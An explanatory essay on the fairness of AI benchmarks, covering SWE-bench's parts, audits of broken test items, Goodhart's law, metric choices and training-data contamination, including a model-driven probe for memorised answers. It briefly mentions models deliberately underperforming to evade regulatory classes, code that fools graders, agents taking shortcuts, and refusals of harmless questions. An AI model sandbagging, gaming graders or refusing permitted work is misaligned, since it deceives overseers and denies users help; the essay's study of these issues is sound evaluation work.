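# Why AI benchmarks are hard to make fair, and why weak evaluation persists

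## What an AI benchmark is and what would make it fair

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers cite them as evidence that a new method beats an old one, and lawmakers have begun to write benchmarks into regulation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a groove in a surface that supported a levelling rod, so that surveyors could measure heights from a known point. A surveyor's mark stays in place however many people use it, but the meaning of an AI benchmark score may change even if the tasks stay the same for years, because developers learn what raises it.

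### The parts of a benchmark

The usual parts of a benchmark are easy to see in SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, the website where programmers store and discuss shared code. They collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept only those that resolved a reported problem, included edits to the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks, or *items*.

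For each item, the model receives a bug report or feature request, averaging 195 words, and a copy of the project's code from before the repair, averaging 438,000 lines. It has to write a patch, a file that lists which lines to change and how. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints an item that is much easier than many of the others. It comes from Django, a framework for building websites, whose username check accepted names that ended in a line break. The programmer who fixed this changed the endings of two search patterns.

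The *grader* is whatever decides if an answer counts as correct: an answer key, a test program, a human or another model. SWE-bench uses two kinds of test programs. Some fail on the faulty code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after a proper repair, and they catch patches that fix one thing but break another. The model has no access to the tests and gets credit only if its patch passes all of them. No one reads the patch or compares it with the human-written one, so an unusual repair can pass, but the grade is only as reliable as the tests. OpenAI later found many tests that reject correct repairs.

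A *metric* then turns the separate grades into one number, here the percentage of items resolved. In 2023, the best model Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 items that software engineers screened for OpenAI, was 80.9%.

The part of a benchmark that readers most easily overlook is the *harness*, the software that runs the model during a test and sets its prompts, tools, retries, and time and token limits. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) No model in 2023 could take in 438,000 lines of code, so the harness had to choose which files to show. When it chose them with an ordinary keyword search, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the items. The same model resolved 4.8% when the harness provided the files that the human programmer had edited, and 5.9% when it also cut those files down to the edited lines and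 those near them. The items and tests were the same each time, so a benchmark score measures the model and harness together. A harness that let the model open files and run code would produce a different score again.

The last part is the *leaderboard*, a public ranking of models by score. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) count it as one of four components of a benchmark, along with the problem, the data and the metric. They don't list a harness, probably because the benchmarks they have in mind hardly need one. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits takes in an image and returns a digit.

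### Keeping the test apart from the training

A model that has trained on a question may answer it from memory, and then its answer is poor evidence of how well it would do on new questions. The standard protection is the *holdout method*, in which researchers split their data in two, train on one part however they like, and measure performance only on the other.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write out what this measures. For a model $f$ and a test set $D_e$ of inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the measured error is

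$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. On SWE-bench the penalty is 0 if all tests pass and 1 otherwise, so $\hat{R}$ is simply the share of items the model failed to resolve. But nobody cares much about those particular items. The quantity of interest is the expected error,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),\,Y)\big]$$

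which is the average penalty over everything that might have come from the same source. The measured error is a sound estimate of the expected error under three conditions: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them.

Machine learning came to rely on the holdout method because it had few alternatives. Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that a usable theoretical guarantee of a model's performance would make the method almost unnecessary. Without one, researchers can still try any trick in training and use held-out data to check whether it worked. Reusing that data also saves money, since collecting fresh data for every new model would cost far too much.

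The first train-test split may date from around 1960. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs had scanned 1,800 letters and digits handwritten by 50 people onto punch cards, and Highleyman mailed a copy to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs. Bledsoe trained his program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other 10. The program did badly, getting about 60% of the characters wrong, but the test was fair because it used handwriting the program had never seen.

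Statisticians have long advised researchers not to touch the test set until the very end. Benchmark makers have mostly put their test sets on the internet instead, where developers use them repeatedly. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they should have failed by textbook standards, yet their rankings held up surprisingly well. Language models add a further problem because they train on huge collections of web text, and outsiders usually cannot know what those collections contain. Jimenez and colleagues deliberately drew their own model's training data from 37 projects outside the benchmark, but they had no such control over the data used to train Claude 2.

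Benchmarks became common across AI research in the late 1980s. Funders had grown tired of research that promised more than it delivered, so Charles Wayne, who managed a speech-recognition programme begun in 1986 at DARPA, the US defence research agency, introduced shared datasets and regular tests. The textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, reports that the computational linguist Kenneth Church later credited Wayne with making the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof", and recalled that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. A public repository of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, spread the practice from 1987, and the MNIST collection of handwritten digits followed in 1998. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin at classifying photographs in the ImageNet benchmark, which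 started the rise of deep learning. Researchers later tested language models with exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and then with agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, in which the model has to carry out a piece of work. New benchmarks now appear and are beaten "with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

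### Three demands of fairness

People mean different things when they call a benchmark unfair. Fairness can involve three demands, and a test can meet any one of them and fail the others.

**Every system gets equal terms.** This is hard to apply because someone has to decide what belongs to the model and what belongs to the test conditions. In the original SWE-bench experiments, even when the harness picked the right files, only 58% of the items fitted within the amount of text ChatGPT-3.5 could take in at once, compared with 96% for Claude 2. That limit could be seen as a handicap or as a true weakness that the test ought to show. To save money, the researchers also ran GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the items in some comparisons. Random selection doesn't favour any system, but the smaller sample makes GPT-4's score less certain than the others.

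**The score tracks the ability claimed.** This is called *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. They write this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measurements $M$ on a set of models $F$ support an inference $I$ only together with some assumptions $A$. For example, to infer "This model can do a software engineer's job" from the measurement "This model resolved 80% of these issues", we must assume at least that bug reports from a dozen Python projects resemble the job and that a patch which passes the tests is a good patch. Both assumptions are open to dispute, however high the score is.

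**Effort that doesn't improve a model's ability shouldn't raise its score.** Hardt compares models to students who sit the same exam after different amounts of preparation, where the weaker student may have crammed harder. Teaching a model to program better will also raise its SWE-bench score, as it should. To tell real improvement from cramming, evaluators can check whether the gain carries over to similar problems that are not on the test.

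Suppose two models take the same multiple-choice medical exam, with identical prompts and limits. A doctoral student who builds medical benchmarks, interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), said that results on such questions poorly reflect how models perform in clinical settings. The higher-scoring model may therefore not be the more useful one in a clinic, even though the exam treated both models equally.

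### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of attempts to steer the money supply that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In general use, Goodhart's law means that a measure becomes less useful once people are rewarded for raising it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, with several subtypes. For benchmarks, the three broader categories of chance, changed behaviour and manipulation are enough.

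Chance needs no bad intentions at all. In the simplest model a score $M$ is the true ability $G$ plus random noise:

$$M = G + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise averages zero, so no single score is biased. But picking the highest score selects for luck as well as ability. Suppose a developer tests twenty equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the twenty scores will be about 3.7 points above that version's true level on average, and the version will tend to score lower on a fresh test. A larger test shrinks this effect, but Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

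Changed behaviour is different because something real improves. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine students whose scores on two tests are correlated until a teacher starts to train general test-taking skills. Scores may rise on both tests, but a good score on one is now weaker evidence of a good score on the other. Similarly, a company might concentrate on getting its models to repair Python bugs that come with ready-made tests, and neglect software design or other programming languages. Its models get better at what the benchmark covers, but the score, which used to be a fair sign of general programming ability, is now a sign of something narrower. That need not leave anyone worse off, but past experience with the score becomes a bad guide to new scores.

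Manipulation raises a score without improving the ability being tested, as when a teacher alters grades. With benchmarks, it can mean deliberately training a model on the answers or writing code that fools the grader. Distinguishing manipulation from luck and specialisation matters because each needs a different remedy. Adding test items reduces the role of luck but doesn't stop someone who has the answers. Keeping the items secret addresses that problem, but developers can still specialise in whatever they know the test rewards.

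### Who relies on the scores

The harm a wrong score does depends on who acts on it. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. For researchers, the scores were nearly decisive. One team leader said that if a paper "doesn't beat the benchmark, it won't get published". A misleading test can therefore direct a whole line of research toward methods that do not work.

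People who choose or build products were warier. They were more willing to reject a model for a low score than to choose one for a high score, and one software developer had never seen a launch depend on a benchmark. Buyers who can run a trial first have some protection against a misleading score, but investors have less. Hardt notes that chief executives quote their MMLU results to shareholders, and that an underdog's success on reasoning benchmarks once shook stock markets around the world.

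Regulators are in a harder position. Eriksson and colleagues write that, under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks should help to show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure, and to determine which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Because of the second use, a company may prefer a low score to a high one, to keep its model out of the stricter class. Researchers have shown that developers can make a model underperform on purpose. Companies also use benchmarks in their own safety decisions. OpenAI considers tracking progress in autonomous programming, which SWE-bench Verified was meant to measure, an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

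In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes scores used to guide developers from scores used to certify a finished system. A team that misreads the first kind loses a training cycle, a risk it chose. When a system passes a certification test it should have failed, the harm usually falls on users who had no part in the measurement, and a regulator often cannot try the system out first as a product team can. Certificates of this stricter kind exist for medical devices and aircraft, but Koyejo thinks we mostly do not yet know how to build one for AI systems that people can put to almost any use.

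## Faulty questions and scores that do not mean what they claim

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising. The record had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, after much bigger jumps earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the items that models still failed were hard or faulty. OpenAI had some reason to expect that they were hard, because three engineers had reviewed each item when it picked the benchmark's 500 items from a pool of 1,699.

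### Two audits of programming tests

OpenAI audited the 138 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found that 82 of the items (59.4%) had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI chose items that o3 had trouble with, but these 82 items alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

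In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests were too strict. One of these items comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. A user asked for the diagrams to show the type labels that programmers add to their code. The programmer who made the change wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name before they do anything else. The user's request never mentions the function, so a model can write a correct repair and still fail because its code has no function with that name.

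In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has a function that solves equations of the form $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$. A contributor fixed three bugs in it with a single code change. The benchmark item describes only one of them, a missing solution at $x = 0$, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the bug they had been told about and then fail the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the audited items had other faults.

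OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited that benchmark too. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and some model attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then examined each flagged task inside the project's code, where they could run the tests and study why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, and counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

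Some of the defects were familiar: tests that enforce unstated details of how to write the code, and prompts that omit requirements the tests check. Other prompts misled models toward the wrong behaviour. The last kind of defect helps models, because some tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Lax tests are probably easier to miss because people have little reason to investigate a pass.

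OpenAI traces many of these faults to where the tasks come from. Programmers write tests to check the change they have just made, often after a long discussion that settled the details, and not to define a standard that every correct solution would meet.

OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, so it is not a neutral auditor. However, the Pylint and SymPy items are public, and anyone can run their tests. The second audit also embarrassed OpenAI, which had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only five months earlier.

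### What broken tasks do to a score

Suppose a model solves every sound item in SWE-bench Verified but cannot guess hidden requirements. It fails the 82 faulty items and scores

$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%.$$

The record score of 80.9% was less than three points below this ceiling. If that ceiling is right, the best model had already solved about 97% of the valid questions, and the benchmark could measure almost no further improvement.

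But GPT-5.2 did solve 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, which evidently came from its training data. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce SWE-bench fixes from memory. If a model scores 80.9% with the help of 31 such passes, it has solved only about 89% of the sound items, so two models with the same score can differ considerably in ability.

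The model with the best score on SWE-Bench Pro must have passed some broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the agents' count, so at least 56 of the tasks it passed were broken. The minimum is 105 by the engineers' count. These are minimums because they assume the model passed every sound task.

Lax tests explain part of this. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks according to the agents and 69 according to the engineers. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed 26 to 36 tasks with some other main fault. It may have memorised some of the original repairs, which would let it know the function name that a strict test requires. OpenAI found signs of memorised answers on SWE-Bench Pro, but they were rarer and milder than on Verified. The model may also have guessed some answers from a project's conventions,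 and some of the tasks may be less broken than the reviewers thought.

Tests that are too strict lower the score and tests that are too lax raise it, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The score still has some value. The best result on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. Even by the engineers' higher count, broken tasks could account for at most 34 of those points, so at least 23 came from tasks in which the audit found no fault.

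### Why the hardest questions have the most mistakes

Questions that experts write for a benchmark avoid the problems of recycled code, but they contain errors of their own. The best-documented case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with one of its agents and a group of specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The rest depended on interpretation. Scale AI then did its own check and put the error rate at 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count against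 a question. A conflict with published research doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, so the lower figures may be more accurate, but even 18% is a lot for an exam that companies use to compare models scoring a few points apart.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, later reviewed the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation printed with the answer, which plays no part in grading, so these figures don't show that nearly three quarters of the exam was faulty.

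The scores give a better estimate of the share of questions that were corrected. On text-only questions where the team had corrected the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. On all text-only questions, it rose by 10 points, from 33.4% to 43.3%. If the whole gain came from the corrected questions, they must make up about 26% of the text-only set, because 26% of 38 is roughly 10. The same calculation for the other six models in the comparison gives between 24% and 29%.

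The gains may be somewhat inflated. The team used AI models' answers to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the corrected answers may lean toward what models tend to say. The corrections separated two models that had tied but left the ranking of the seven otherwise unchanged.

Most of the faulty answers were simply wrong. One question concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a second model draft its text. The main model accepts each drafted token with probability

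$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right),$$

where the two $P$s are the probabilities that the main model and the drafting model give to that token. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The two probabilities are then equal and the answer is exactly 1. The official answer was "less than 1", because its author had been thinking of tiny rounding differences between computer chips' routines. A specialist could easily make this mistake, and few people outside the specialty would catch it.

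The review process for Humanity's Last Exam was not designed to catch wrong answers. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The way the organisers selected questions made things worse. They kept a question only if leading models got it wrong, and a model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong answer key looks as if it has failed. Suppose a share $p$ of the submitted questions have wrong keys and models fail all of them, while they fail a share $q$ of the sound questions. Among the questions that survive the filter, the share with wrong keys is

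$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}.$$

Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong answer keys. If models fail half of the sound questions, about 10% of the questions that survive the filter have wrong keys. If better models fail only a tenth of the sound questions, 34% of the survivors have wrong keys. The share of wrong keys among the surviving questions therefore rises as models improve, even if the people writing the questions are as careful as before.

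Easy questions can be faulty too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, but that at least one of a panel of models had failed. The researchers wrote the questions in groups of close variants and removed every group whose original question fewer than three out of four people could solve, which left 251 groups. A closer audit then removed another 115, or 46%, because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, unreliable grading or variants that changed the task. Checking these questions didn't require a doctorate, so the difficulty of the subject cannot explain such a high rate. Much of it is probably due to selecting questions that models had failed.

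Very difficult questions raise both problems at once. Items in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, can take specialists hours or days. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) expect that people will eventually be unable to tell a hard question from an ambiguous one, or to confirm a proposed answer. They suggest having AI models search one another's answers for specific errors, with people deciding when the AI judges disagree about an alleged error. Someone who cannot verify a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether one step follows from the last. In a trial on mathematics with eight models, the resulting scores correlated well with those from ordinary benchmarks. But when an answer passes, we learn only that no critic found a convincing error in it.

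### From passing items to having an ability

Even if every item is sound, inferring an ability from a score still requires assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka work out which assumptions each kind of conclusion needs, using ImageNet as one of their cases. The best error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

A model should do as well on fresh photographs from the same source as it did on ImageNet, as long as the statistical conditions of the holdout method hold. Expecting the same score on other collections also requires assuming that the model's performance doesn't depend on how ImageNet's makers gathered their pictures. Researchers have tested this assumption and found that scores often drop sharply on new collections, while the ranking of models stays much the same.

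We can conclude that the model is good at image classification in general only if we also assume that the benchmark represents that task fairly. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and 120 of them are dog breeds. About a fifth of its pictures could reasonably carry more than one label, though only one counts as correct. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the claim that ImageNet error rates are error rates for image classification. They accept the weaker claim that a model that does better on ImageNet is usually better at classifying images, which is enough to track progress.

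A good benchmark score also doesn't show that a model is useful for a particular job. GraphCast, a machine-learning system for weather forecasting, beat the leading physics-based system on several important measures in the WeatherBench benchmark. But its longer-range forecasts tend to be blurry, and it provides no estimate of uncertainty, which energy companies need for planning. These companies could not choose a system from the benchmark's standard scores alone.

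Makers of language-model benchmarks often want to measure qualities that have no agreed definition, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78% defined what they were supposed to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% took at least some of their items from whatever data was easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

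Convenient data can narrow a test in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model would cope with larger ones.

In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of word problems, generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. Its makers wrote new questions, had people check them, and stated plainly what the questions involved. The reviewers think leaked questions have probably raised scores over time, but they object mainly to treating a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

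These percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. It judges benchmarks mainly by what their makers wrote about them, but a benchmark could be valid even if nobody argued that it was.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used data to test benchmark labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge". They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that separated the models poorly or had formatting trouble, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. The two abilities could be distinct even so, because stronger models tend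 to do better at everything and Desai and colleagues did not correct for that. Still, a high "reasoning" score is weak evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular, rather than strong in general.

Safety benchmarks had the reverse problem. Those with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite ways. Desai and colleagues don't blame poor construction, since a word like "bias" may cover many separate things. Still, a good result on one bias test gives little basis for predicting the result on another.

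Benchmarks that used an AI model as the grader also ranked models similarly, and sharing this grading method predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did. These benchmarks may partly measure how well a model writes the kind of answer that AI graders score highly.

Individual benchmarks can also be mislabeled. BBQ, a bias test, might describe a man and a woman who both go to the gym and ask which of them is strong, when the correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model with a prejudice about men and women may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. This matters because companies often report BBQ as their only bias test when they release a model. OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, did match its label.

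### How the metric changes the claim

The same answers can support different claims depending on how we score them. Under ImageNet's usual metric, a model makes five guesses per picture and is marked correct if any of them matches the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model would get full credit for guessing miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. It would get none for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects from the street scene around the dog, even though those guesses fit the picture better overall.

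With language models, the choice often comes down to whether a model has to succeed once or every time. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each of their 544 questions, which form 136 groups of four close variants. If $c$ of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

A model with five correct answers out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but its chance of four correct answers in a row ($\text{pass}^4$) is 5/15, or 33%. Its chance of at least one correct answer in four is 100%. The strictest measure is the product of the $\text{pass}^4$ values for the four variants, so a model needs 16 correct answers out of 16 to get credit for a group.

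| Model | Correct on a single try | At least 1 of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct. When only one answer had to be correct, the weakest of the 18 models looked almost as good as the best. That measure might suit a programmer who can generate several patches and keep one that works. A company that wants a model to read invoices unattended should care much more about the last column.

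A low score in that column does not necessarily mean that a model is erratic. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, a model correct 97.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of groups, since $0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$. It scored 92.4% because its errors were mostly repeated failures on the same few questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Both kinds of failure are bad for someone relying on the model, but trying again helps only with the second.

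The scoring rules also affect what "reliable" means. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of cases, and Kelly and colleagues counted those refusals as failures because the questions were harmless. Counting them as correct would raise its strictest score from 63.0% to 67.4%. That change would make sense in a study of perception and reasoning, but not in a study of how often users get the answer they need.

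Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so the 86% does not imply a 14% failure rate on everyday questions. It also does not show that the best models are less reliable than people. Individual people working without calculators or other tools answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, but nobody asked them to answer every variant four times.

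## How test questions and test formats enter training

Even flawless questions can give misleading scores if a model's training data contains them or close copies of them, a problem called *contamination*. It is often unintentional, because developers train models on trillions of words from the web, far more than they could read, and public test items can easily be among them.

### Routes into the training data

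The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is through an ordinary web page. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a family of French-English language models from the French public research institute Inria, also traces how test items reached other developers' models. They found an educational website that carried a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. The site's pages were in DCLM, a public collection of filtered web text used to train OLMo 2, whose developers publish all its training data. A search for exact matches found 24% of all MMLU questions in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for the previous OLMo.

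Godey and colleagues suspected that quality filters had contributed to the increase. Most of the web is junk, so developers use a small program to rate each page and keep only the best-rated ones. The Inria team hid 35 test items among 99,965 web pages and used four filters to rank all the documents. The filter behind DCLM put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% would therefore retain all of those items and make them about 20 times as common in the remaining data. This was a side effect of training the filter to prefer clear explanations and answered questions, which exam items resemble. Inria's own filter, which rates general writing quality, did not noticeably favour the test items.

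A developer can also delete every copy of a benchmark from its training data and still train on the material used to make the benchmark. HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the likeliest continuation of a passage, took many of its passages from the how-to website WikiHow. Godey and colleagues found the last sentence together with the correct ending in OLMo 2's training data for 19% of the passages they checked, typically about a dozen times. The problem is worse for SWE-bench, which tests models on bugs that programmers have already fixed. Every later copy of the project contains the fix, and release notes and discussions often describe it.

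Paraphrased or translated test questions are hard to find in training data because they keep the question and its answer but change the words a developer would search for. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, lists paraphrased items and datasets derived from benchmarks among the known ways that test material enters training.

Many developers train on text that an older model wrote. If the older model memorised a test item, it may reproduce it, possibly reworded, in the training text of a developer who never downloaded the benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites a finding of small amounts of benchmark-specific material in Alpaca, a popular training set written by an OpenAI model. The finding doesn't show whether that model was reciting something or imitating a familiar kind of question.

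Finally, developers can include test items deliberately, or leave them in knowing that some are probably there. The Inria team considered removing test items from its training data but chose not to, because it would then have to compare its models with those of rivals that had not removed them thoroughly. The team also presents this dilemma as a game between developers.

### Methods of detection and where they fail

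The most direct check is to look for the test in the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is feasible for 1,535 tasks but much harder for the trillions of words used in a model's main training. When Godey and colleagues searched for exact MMLU questions, they missed copies with different formatting and wrongly flagged generic questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

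Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for test questions. In *Position*, Zhang et al. (2025) argue that developers who report results on public tests should publish either the overlap between those tests and their training data or the training data itself.

Even a complete list of leaked questions wouldn't show how much the leak raised a model's score. All ten models that Godey and colleagues compared did better on the MMLU questions found in OLMo 2's training data than on the others, by 3.8 to 8.5 points. But OLMo 2's advantage was 6.2 points, smaller than the 8.4 points of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with different training data. The questions may have leaked into all ten models' training data, or they may just be easier. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites as evidence of contamination a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found performance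 gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the programming problems most and least similar to the training data. A similar doubt applies to that result, because problems that resemble a lot of public code are probably also more routine.

Some benchmark makers put a *marker string*, also called a canary, in their files. Because this random sequence of characters appears nowhere else, developers can find and discard any document that contains it, and a model that reproduces it was evidently trained on such a document. The marker doesn't help when someone pastes a question into a forum without it. It also doesn't help with SWE-bench repairs, which were in the projects' public code before the benchmark existed.

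Evaluators who can't see the training data can check for contamination by writing a new test that closely resembles the original. In 2024 Scale AI produced GSM1k, a set of new grade-school mathematics problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that has learned to solve such problems should score about the same on both sets, while one that has memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k. Several smaller models did worse, but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both. This method measures how much contamination raises scores, which a list of matches between the test and the training data cannot do. However, it requires the two sets to be equally hard, since any unnoticed difference in difficulty looks like contamination or hides it.

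Publication dates allow a similar comparison without the need to write a matching test. LiveCodeBench records when each of its programming problems was published, so evaluators can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training data ends. A sharp drop after that date suggests that the model had seen the earlier problems. But the later problems may be harder, and some may be old problems reworded. Evaluators also have to trust the company's statement of when the training data ends.

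### OpenAI's memory probe

The remaining method is to prompt the model to find out what it has memorized. OpenAI did this for every item in SWE-bench Verified as part of the February 2026 analysis in which it stopped using the benchmark. It used GPT-5 to question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

For each item, GPT-5 received the identification number, the description, the human-written fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to produce information that model could have only from training. GPT-5 could rewrite its questions, change the other model's general instructions or supply the first words of the answer, and it adjusted its approach after each reply. A judge model rated every reply from "none" to "strong" for signs of contamination. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a second judge checked the strong cases for hints that gave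 too much away. OpenAI staff then reviewed the strong cases by hand and published one for each model.

Gemini 3 Flash provided the clearest evidence. Given only the number of the Django item about usernames that end in a line break, it described the bug and wrote out the fix, with the right file, both corrected search patterns and the exact line numbers. The item number contains none of this information, so the model must have seen the fix in training.

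GPT-5.2 was given the number of another Django item and part of its title, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the function and reproduced the two lines that the real fix had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. But it wrongly put those lines before the code that looks for a substitute for the username, such as an email address, instead of after it. There, they would reject anyone who logged in with a substitute.

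Claude Opus 4.5 had clearly trained on code from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, but the evidence doesn't show that it had seen the solution to the test item taken from that library. Claude correctly quoted a two-line comment and the four lines of code below it. The repair deleted those lines. They were in Astropy's public code before the repair, and any model that takes the test gets them as part of the faulty code.

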